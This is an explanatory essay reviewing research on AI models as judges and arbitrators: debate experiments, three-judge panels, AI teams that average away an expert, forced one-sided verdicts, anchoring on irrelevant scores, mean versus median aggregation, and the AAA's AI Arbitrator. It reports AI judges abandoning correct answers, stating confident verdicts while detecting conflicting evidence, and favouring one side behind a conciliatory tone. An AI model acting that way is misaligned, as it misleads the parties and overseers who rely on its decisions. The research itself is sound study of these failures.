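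Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a sharper contrast between people and AI. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns. Judges chose between the statements before and after the debate.

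| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The human gain of 16 points partly reflects a low starting point. Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, and the group began below the 50 per cent that guessing would produce and finished about 8 points above it. However, people who heard a single adviser showed no gain, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

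The AI judges had probably seen most of the facts in training, so they had little to learn from the advocates. In earlier studies that Carro and colleagues review, debate helped when the advocates could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, and much less reliably when the judge had the same material. An AI chair that reads the whole case file is more like the second kind of judge, so two advocates may add little to what it would have concluded alone, and they may occasionally persuade it to abandon a correct answer.

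#### Judges that check and judges that summarise

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its experiments, which used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, a proposer model solved each problem and defended its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge marked the solution right or wrong. The two models were not always opposed, because the critic could agree, but the judge still had no middle verdict.

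The table compares these debates with sessions in which only the proposer spoke. The macro-F1 score gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
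|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% and 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% and 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% and 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% and 53% |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic, tending to summarise the disagreement instead. With only five pairings, the study can't separate the effect of checking from that of a better critic or a generally more capable judge. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues simplified the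 judge's instructions.

Argument after the critic's opening statement made little difference. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases whether it read the whole debate or only that statement. The critic also helped a better judge less. In the Qwen3.5-122B pairing, the gain from the critic fell from 14 points to 3.3 when a model as large as the advocates replaced the judge.

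The same distinction would matter in the hotel case. If the builder's advocate says that an invoice covers work on a different building, a judge that checks will read the address on the invoice, while a judge that summarises will note the disagreement and choose a winner on some other basis.

#### Three AI judges who have to agree

Carro and colleagues also put AI judges on panels of three, which allows a rough comparison with a tribunal. All three were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic, and they discussed the question together after the debate. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25 per cent of the time when the panel did not have to agree, and 54 per cent of the time when it did. On panels that had to agree, judges in the majority changed theirs 5 per cent of the time.

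Accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent during the discussions that required agreement. The loss came from panels in which two of the three judges started with the true belief; these panels' accuracy fell from 93 to 82 per cent. A simple majority vote without discussion was more accurate. In the voting model of a human tribunal, a chair who insists on unanimity may end up at the midpoint. These panels had no midpoint, so they could agree only if one side gave way completely, and sometimes that side had the right answer.

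Carro and colleagues found that panels of seven with mixed models and personalities became more accurate through discussion, going from 58 to 64 per cent. They varied the models and personalities together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

### Choosing a side when the evidence is mixed

A judge restricted to two verdicts can't report that the evidence points both ways. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, let AI judges report conflicting evidence and found that they often failed to do so. The judges heard no advocates. They checked factual claims against evidence that human fact-checkers had collected, and could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient.

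One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods, so the dataset labelled the evidence as conflicting. A panel of three AI judges answered that the evidence refuted the claim, with an average confidence of 96 per cent.

The panel wrongly picked a side on 18.7 per cent of the 150 claims with conflicting evidence. Four newer models, each judging alone, did so on 21.3 to 48.0 per cent. Those rates came from instructions that strongly encouraged the "conflicting" verdict and gave three worked examples of it. When Xu only listed the four possible answers, the newer models picked a side on 59 to 64 per cent of the same claims.

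At least two of the judges had often detected the conflict. In a separate conversation, Xu showed the judges the same evidence and asked only whether it contained material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. For one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, Terra answered yes only 8 per cent of the time and Sonnet 12 per cent. The other two models did not answer the question reliably enough for Xu to draw a conclusion.

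Majority voting hid some of the judges' doubt. Of the 27 wrongly one-sided panel verdicts that Xu examined, 13 came from a two-to-one vote in which the third judge had not picked a side.

This is the opposite error to a compromise award, because the judge overstates how clearly the evidence favours one side. The panel also picked a side on 6 of 35 claims with insufficient evidence, a rate similar to that for claims with conflicting evidence. Xu suggests that the models may tend to avoid answers that favour neither side, perhaps because their training rewarded confident guesses.

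Some models also made the opposite error, labelling one-sided claims as conflicting. Mistral Small 4 did this for 18 per cent of the one-sided claims, although it had the lowest rate of wrongly picking a side on conflicting ones. All of these rates depend on the dataset's labels, and nobody has independently checked the labels on the conflicting claims. Some of the apparent errors, perhaps including the one about masks, may be defensible readings of the evidence.

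In arbitration, the standard of proof can make a one-sided verdict correct even when the evidence is mixed. If the evidence of breach in the hotel case is evenly balanced, the builder should win outright. The judges in Xu's experiment had no such rule to justify choosing a side.

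## AI systems that are free to give a middle answer

An AI judge that must name a winner can't split the difference, so its verdicts don't show whether it would if it could. Other experiments allow a middle answer, though none of them puts an AI chair between two opposed advocates. In one, AI systems settled on middle positions that an expert had already told them were wrong.

### Teams that average away their expert

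*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of AI models can do as well as its best member. The three exercises come from research on human teams. In NASA Moon Survival, the team imagines a crash on the moon and ranks 15 pieces of equipment by importance. Lost at Sea is the same exercise set after a yacht fire. In Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates, and the information everyone shares points to the wrong one.

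Pappu and colleagues scored each team by its total error. For each item, they took the difference between the rank the team gave it and the correct rank (NASA's, in the moon exercise), then added up the differences. If an item belongs in 13th place and the team puts it 8th, the error grows by 5.

Each team had four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, four of GPT-4o-mini, or two of each. The agents formed their own opinions, discussed the task for four rounds and then voted. In the version most relevant here, only one agent received the expert information. Some teams didn't know which agent that was, while others knew and had instructions written to make them defer to it as much as possible. The table shows how much larger the team's error was than the error the expert made when working alone.

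| Exercise | Team not told who the expert was | Team told who the expert was |
|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 79% larger | 82% larger |
| Lost at Sea | 56% larger | 59% larger |
| Student Body President | 99% larger | 74% larger |

The differences between the two columns are within the margin of error. The teams therefore had more difficulty using the expert's expertise than finding the expert.

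The transcripts suggest why. In one moon exercise, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list, explaining that the crew would land on the sunlit side and that their spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent agreed that the expert had made valid points, considered "the arguments on both sides" and proposed 8th place as a compromise, although no agent had offered a new fact about heaters.

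Pappu and colleagues had an AI model label this kind of behaviour in 30 conversations per exercise, all from teams that knew who the expert was. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94 per cent of the labels. The next table shows how each behaviour correlated with the team's shortfall against the expert. A positive number means teams did worse when the behaviour was more common.

| Behaviour | NASA Moon Survival | Student Body President |
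|---|---|---|
| Non-experts proposed a middle position | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| The expert gave way | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Non-experts deferred to the expert | −0.44 | −0.68 |

Lost at Sea showed the same pattern, but too weakly to be statistically significant. Correlations also can't prove that compromise caused the errors. For example, an expert that explained itself badly might have caused both more haggling and a worse team ranking.

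Larger teams did worse, which is what averaging would predict. If one expert and *n* − 1 others simply average their positions, the result lies this far from the expert's view towards everyone else's:

(*n* − 1) / *n*

That is half the distance in a team of two, three-quarters in a team of four and seven-eighths in a team of eight. Pappu and colleagues tested all three sizes, and the shortfall grew with team size in every exercise.

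Compromise also had benefits. The teams did at least as well as their average member, so discussion seems to have moved the non-experts towards the right answer even as it moved the expert away from it. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to ruin the team's result, the result barely suffered. They suspect this is because compromise diluted the saboteur's view, as it had the expert's. An AI chair that compromised in the same way would reduce the influence of both absurd and correct submissions.

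#### How far the result carries over

The models in these exercises were small ones from 2024, and the agents were equal teammates with a common goal. An AI advocate in the hotel case doesn't share the chair's goal of finding the right figure, and a chair with that information may trust the advocate's submissions less than a colleague's opinion.

Pappu and colleagues conjecture that the habit comes from training that makes models agreeable, but they didn't compare the models with versions that had not had such training.

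The headline figure in the paper's summary, losses of up to 41.1 per cent "even when explicitly told who the expert is", comes from a second set of experiments. In these, teams drawn from a wider range of models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 100 questions from each of five standard tests.

| Test | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member correct |
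|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The 41.1 per cent belongs to Humanity's Last Exam. It compares a team that did not know who the expert was with a perfect team that always picked a correct member if it had one:

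(47.5 − 28) / 47.5 ≈ 0.41

For teams that knew which model was the expert, the same calculation gives 24 per cent. Those teams beat the best single model on four of the five tests, but Pappu and colleagues named a different expert for each question according to which model did best on it, information that a single model didn't have. Many of these questions also have no answer halfway between right and wrong, so they are a poor test of averaging.

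#### A presiding judge that changes its mind

An AI with the title of presiding judge can also give way. *Agents on the Bench* (2024) includes a simulated criminal case in which three AI judges had to agree on a prison sentence. After the discussion, the presiding judge changed its recommendation to 54 months, which the other two supported. In its decision, it praised the sentence for "achieving a balance between punishment and rehabilitation".

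It is hard to call this an unprincipled compromise, because the presiding judge cited the defendant's remorse and clean record, which courts commonly take into account. But as with human arbitrators, the written reasons would look much the same whether the judge had been persuaded or had merely stopped objecting. This is also a single example, and nobody knows what the correct sentence was.

### One model with two opposed instructions

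A chair told to "reconcile" two submissions may face incompatible demands. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation by giving one model two opposed roles at once, with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. The eight pairs of roles included a buyer and a seller, and a conservative and a progressive.

Five models answered 20 tasks for each pair. Lee and colleagues wrote the tasks so that half leaned towards one role and half towards the other. They also reversed the order of the roles, phrased the double instruction in three ways and ran everything three times:

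8 pairs × 20 tasks × 3 phrasings × 2 orders × 3 runs × 5 models = 14,400 responses

Another AI model then labelled each response. It classed 45 per cent as taking a side, 30 per cent as compromises, 23 per cent as keeping the two roles apart, and 2 per cent as refusals.

The labelling model also scored each response from −2 (fully one role) to +2 (fully the other), with zero as the midpoint. Of the compromises, 35 per cent leaned towards one role. For the buyer and seller pair, the closest to two parties in a dispute, only 30 per cent of the compromises were at the midpoint, and 62 per cent leaned towards the buyer. Among all responses for that pair, 48 per cent openly took the buyer's side and 14 per cent the seller's.

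A chair's decision might mention both sides' arguments and adopt a conciliatory tone while giving one side most of what it asked for. This fault is different from drifting to the middle, and a reader could easily miss it. Models' ordinary responses openly acknowledged a conflict between the two roles only 22 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent when the models were asked directly whether the roles were compatible.

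These tasks had no right answer, so a lean towards the buyer isn't an error in the way that a wrong award is. The models were small or mid-sized, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They also had two conflicting roles, whereas an AI chair has one role and reads two opposed arguments.

#### The wording of the task

The phrasing of the double instruction changed the pattern considerably. Models more often kept the two roles apart when the instruction addressed them separately ("As A... As B..."), and more often took a side when it blended the two sets of traits without naming the roles. On average, about 28 per cent of responses would have needed a different label for the results from any two of the three phrasings to match, compared with 3 per cent for paraphrases of the same phrasing.

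But the wording had much less effect on which side the responses favoured. An instruction such as "do not compromise" might therefore change how an AI chair's decision looks more than it changes which side the decision favours. Lee and colleagues warn against treating a change of wording as a solution.

AI systems are sometimes instructed to seek compromise. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), people played the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, and an AI played the buyer. The two argued about a refund, their negative reviews of each other and an apology. A GPT-5 model mediated some of the disputes, with instructions to be neutral and guide the two towards a voluntary agreement. It suggested trade-offs significantly more often than inexperienced human mediators did.

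A mediator can leave both parties better off by arranging a trade, for example when the buyer mostly wants the refund and the seller mostly wants a bad review removed. An AI chair told to "reconcile" two submissions might arrange the same kind of trade, and so repeat the vote-trading that critics dislike in human tribunals.

### Judges that have already seen a number

An AI chair usually knows what each side wants before it decides. In the wage experiments, the parties' offers influenced human arbitrators even when researchers had set the offers without regard to the facts. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in AI models that grade written work.

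Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. In one condition the model saw only the task, the text and the marking guide. In another it also saw a note that the text was a revision, the attempt number and an earlier score. The models weren't told that the earlier score was a random number below 4, unrelated to the text.

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores dropped by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.3 70B's dropped by less than 0.03. Small shifts can matter near a pass mark. Claude's pass rate fell by about 22 percentage points, and GPT-4.1's by about 14.

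It would be tempting to conclude that AI judges average their own view with whatever number they find. The details point elsewhere. Suppose a judge would give a text 4.2 and puts one-fifth of the weight on the earlier score:

0.8 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.56

0.8 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.96

A judge that averages should be harsher after an earlier score of 1 than after a 3. In the few cases that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined closely, adding the note with the earlier score made a marked difference, but changing the score made comparatively little. The pattern was clearest in GPT-4.1. The models may have reacted mainly to being told that an earlier reviewer had failed the text, which is sensible to consider if true.

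This experiment is therefore good evidence that irrelevant material can move an AI judge, but weaker evidence that AI judges split the difference. Every earlier score was also below the pass mark, so the experiment didn't test whether a high one pulls scores up. Neither asking the judge to reason step by step nor warning it to disregard the note reduced the effect on scores, though Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this on only one combination of model and task. The warning did improve accuracy in a separate experiment, in which AI judges sorted a company's data into categories.

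#### A player's claimed odds

An earlier score comes from a supposed colleague with no interest in the result. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) studies war games, where the situation is closer to a party's demand. A player proposes a move and claims certain odds of success, and an adjudicator decides how difficult the move really is. A player who wants the move to succeed has a reason to exaggerate those odds.

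The experiment measured how closely an AI adjudicator's difficulty rating followed the player's claimed odds. A correlation of −1 means the adjudicator adopted the player's number, and zero means the number didn't predict the rating. Under a "semi-rigid" method, the correlation was −0.93 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −0.60 for Claude Opus 5. Under a "free" method, it was −0.14 for the same version of Opus 5. A panel of four AI judges using a third method had a correlation of +0.09.

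The choice of procedure affected the correlation more than the choice of model did. Changing the procedure moved the correlation by 0.46 for Opus 5 and 0.62 for Gemini, while changing the model within a procedure moved it by at most 0.33. This is encouraging for anyone designing an AI chair, since they can choose the procedure.

A high correlation isn't necessarily a sign of error, however, because some players may state accurate odds. The adjudicator also produced both numbers in the same response, so *Thumb on the scale* treats the correlation as a description of how the adjudicator composed its answer rather than as an independent check. The adjudicator had only one claimed figure to follow, whereas an AI chair would have two opposing ones.

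### Taking the mean or the median

Designers can also build compromise into an AI tribunal, or keep it out, through the arithmetic that combines several opinions. Suppose three AI judges value the hotel owner's loss at 2, 8 and 9 million. The mean is:

(2 + 8 + 9) / 3 ≈ 6.3 million

The median, the middle figure once they are in order, is 8 million. None of the judges supports the mean of 6.3 million, while one supports 8 million and another is close to it. If the lowest judge's figure drops to zero, the mean falls to about 5.7 million but the median stays at 8 million. An outlier affects the mean in proportion to how extreme it is. The median is like the chair's figure in the voting model, which wins because it lies between the other two.

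Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DLawBench*, worked out how often the choice between the median and the mean matters. In their test, an AI lawyer interviews a simulated client and writes a memo, which three AI judges mark against a checklist. If two judges mark a point as covered and the third doesn't, the marks are 1, 1 and 0. The median is 1, the same as the majority's mark, while the mean is 0.67, which no judge gave.

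Zhang and colleagues used the median and calculated how using the mean instead would have changed 168,383 scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1. On the two measures that depend most on professional judgment, over half of the scores would have moved by more than 0.05, and the average change was about 0.06. The comparison shows that the two rules often give different scores, but not which is more accurate.

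The median can be wrong. If three judges put a loss at 2, 3 and 9 million and the true figure is 9 million, the median is 3 million, which is further off than the mean of 4.7 million. The median protects against one stray estimate but fails when two judges make the same mistake, as copies of one model or models with similar training may well do.

The median also makes no difference when there are only two figures, because it is the same as their average. *DLawBench* has this problem when an AI judge is excluded from marking a model from its own company. Zhang and colleagues then average the two remaining judges' scores.

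An AI chair with two submissions and no view of its own is in the same position. It needs a third figure, such as its own estimate of the loss, based on the evidence. Suppose the builder's advocate proposes zero, the owner's advocate proposes 10 million, and the chair estimates 8 million. The table shows what happens if the owner's advocate doubles its demand without new evidence.

| Owner's demand | Mean of the three figures | Median of the three figures |
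|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 6 million | 8 million |
| 20 million | 9.3 million | 8 million |

The median rule makes exaggeration useless only if the chair's estimate is independent of the parties' figures. An AI chair that has read the demand first may raise its estimate, and the median would not correct the error. It would be safer for the chair to estimate the loss before it sees either side's figure.

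### The experiment that nobody seems to have published

A direct test would give an AI chair two partisan submissions with opposing figures, in a case where the researchers know the right figure, and let the AI choose any number. No published experiment appears to do all of this, though several come close.

*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) gives a model two sources that support opposite predictions, one of which is right, and allows it to answer only "high" or "low". The researchers chose this format partly because language models are poor at precise numerical forecasts, and they didn't want that inaccuracy to obscure how a model chose between its sources.

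*Human aversion?* (2025) has a model combine two numerical predictions into one and measures which of the two its answer is closer to. But the predictions come from people or computer programs, and neither source is arguing for a side.

A test of compromise could use real awards as the right answers. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) tests how well models predict the sums that the European Court of Human Rights awards for suffering and other harm that has no price. The models' reasoning often looked plausible, but their predictions were not reliably better than always guessing the median award from past cases. Some multiplied a sum by the number of applicants when the Court hadn't. If models make errors this large with no advocates present, a test of compromise has to measure those errors first, because a chair that is bad at valuation could otherwise look like one that splits the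 difference.

Doubling the demand while the evidence stays fixed gets around this difficulty, because it compares the chair with itself. Suppose the hotel owner's true loss is 8 million and the builder's advocate always proposes zero. When the owner's demand goes from 10 to 20 million, the midpoint rises from 5 to 10 million. If the chair awards 7.4 million in the first run and 8.4 million in the second, the weight it puts on the midpoint is:

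(8.4 − 7.4) / (10 − 5) = 0.2

This is the same kind of weight that Bazerman and Farber estimated for human wage arbitrators. It doesn't depend on the chair being good at valuation, because a constant error would cancel out. The researchers couldn't learn much from either award alone, since the first is a little too low and the second a little too high. They would need many runs of many cases, because a model's answers also vary by chance.

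Researchers would still have to find out whether the chair was anchored or had reasonably treated the higher demand as information. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) has a suitable design, although its questions are factual and involve no dispute. A model is shown the same number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. If its estimate moves equally far in both cases, the model is not treating the number as information.

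### AI arbitrators already in use

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) began offering an AI arbitrator in November 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls it the first tool a major arbitration institution has used to generate awards. According to Gowling WLG, another law firm, it handles only construction disputes argued entirely on paper, and both sides must opt in.

The name of the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator is a little misleading, since a person makes the decision. According to the association's web page, *AI Arbitrator*, the parties submit their arguments and evidence, and the AI summarises them. Both sides can correct the summaries. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final version. The parties never see the AI's draft or its analysis of the issues.

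The AAA reports that cases finish 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost at least 35 per cent less. It does not appear to have published how the awards compare with the sums claimed, so outsiders can't tell whether they cluster near the middle. Even data on the final awards wouldn't isolate the AI's contribution, because the human arbitrator may have changed the figure. A useful record would include both sides' figures, the AI's draft and the final award for each case.

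The American Arbitration Association advertises in its leaflet *AI Arbitrator* (2025) that it trained the system of the same name on its own construction awards so that it reflects "real arbitrator logic". Gowling WLG puts the number of awards at more than 1,500. Some construction arbitrators admitted to Thomson and Orman that they occasionally compromise, and the system could have learned to do the same. But it would also have learned from awards that gave one side everything, and nobody has published whether it tends to compromise.

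Human review might not remove a compromise from the draft. An arbitrator who reads a proposed award of 5 million has already seen a number, just as the AI judges had seen an earlier score, and may find a middling figure too reasonable to question. Courts may also start to ask how much of the work the arbitrator did. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award because of overreliance on AI.

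The AAA also sells a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same system to give a party a non-binding preview of how an arbitrator might see its case. In principle, a lawyer could run a rough version of the missing experiment by entering the same evidence with a demand of 10 million and then 20 million, and seeing whether the assessment changes. If exaggerated demands led to higher assessments, a claimant could also use the simulator to find the most profitable demand.

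Any published pattern in how AI models decide cases may not last long, because the models change. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which AI models decided 99 real disputes between a cryptocurrency exchange and its customers. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. The next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, changed 11 of its predecessor's decisions, 10 of them in the exchange's favour, mostly because it was stricter about what customers had to prove. The models decided only who won, not how much to award, but a new version could also treat damages differently.
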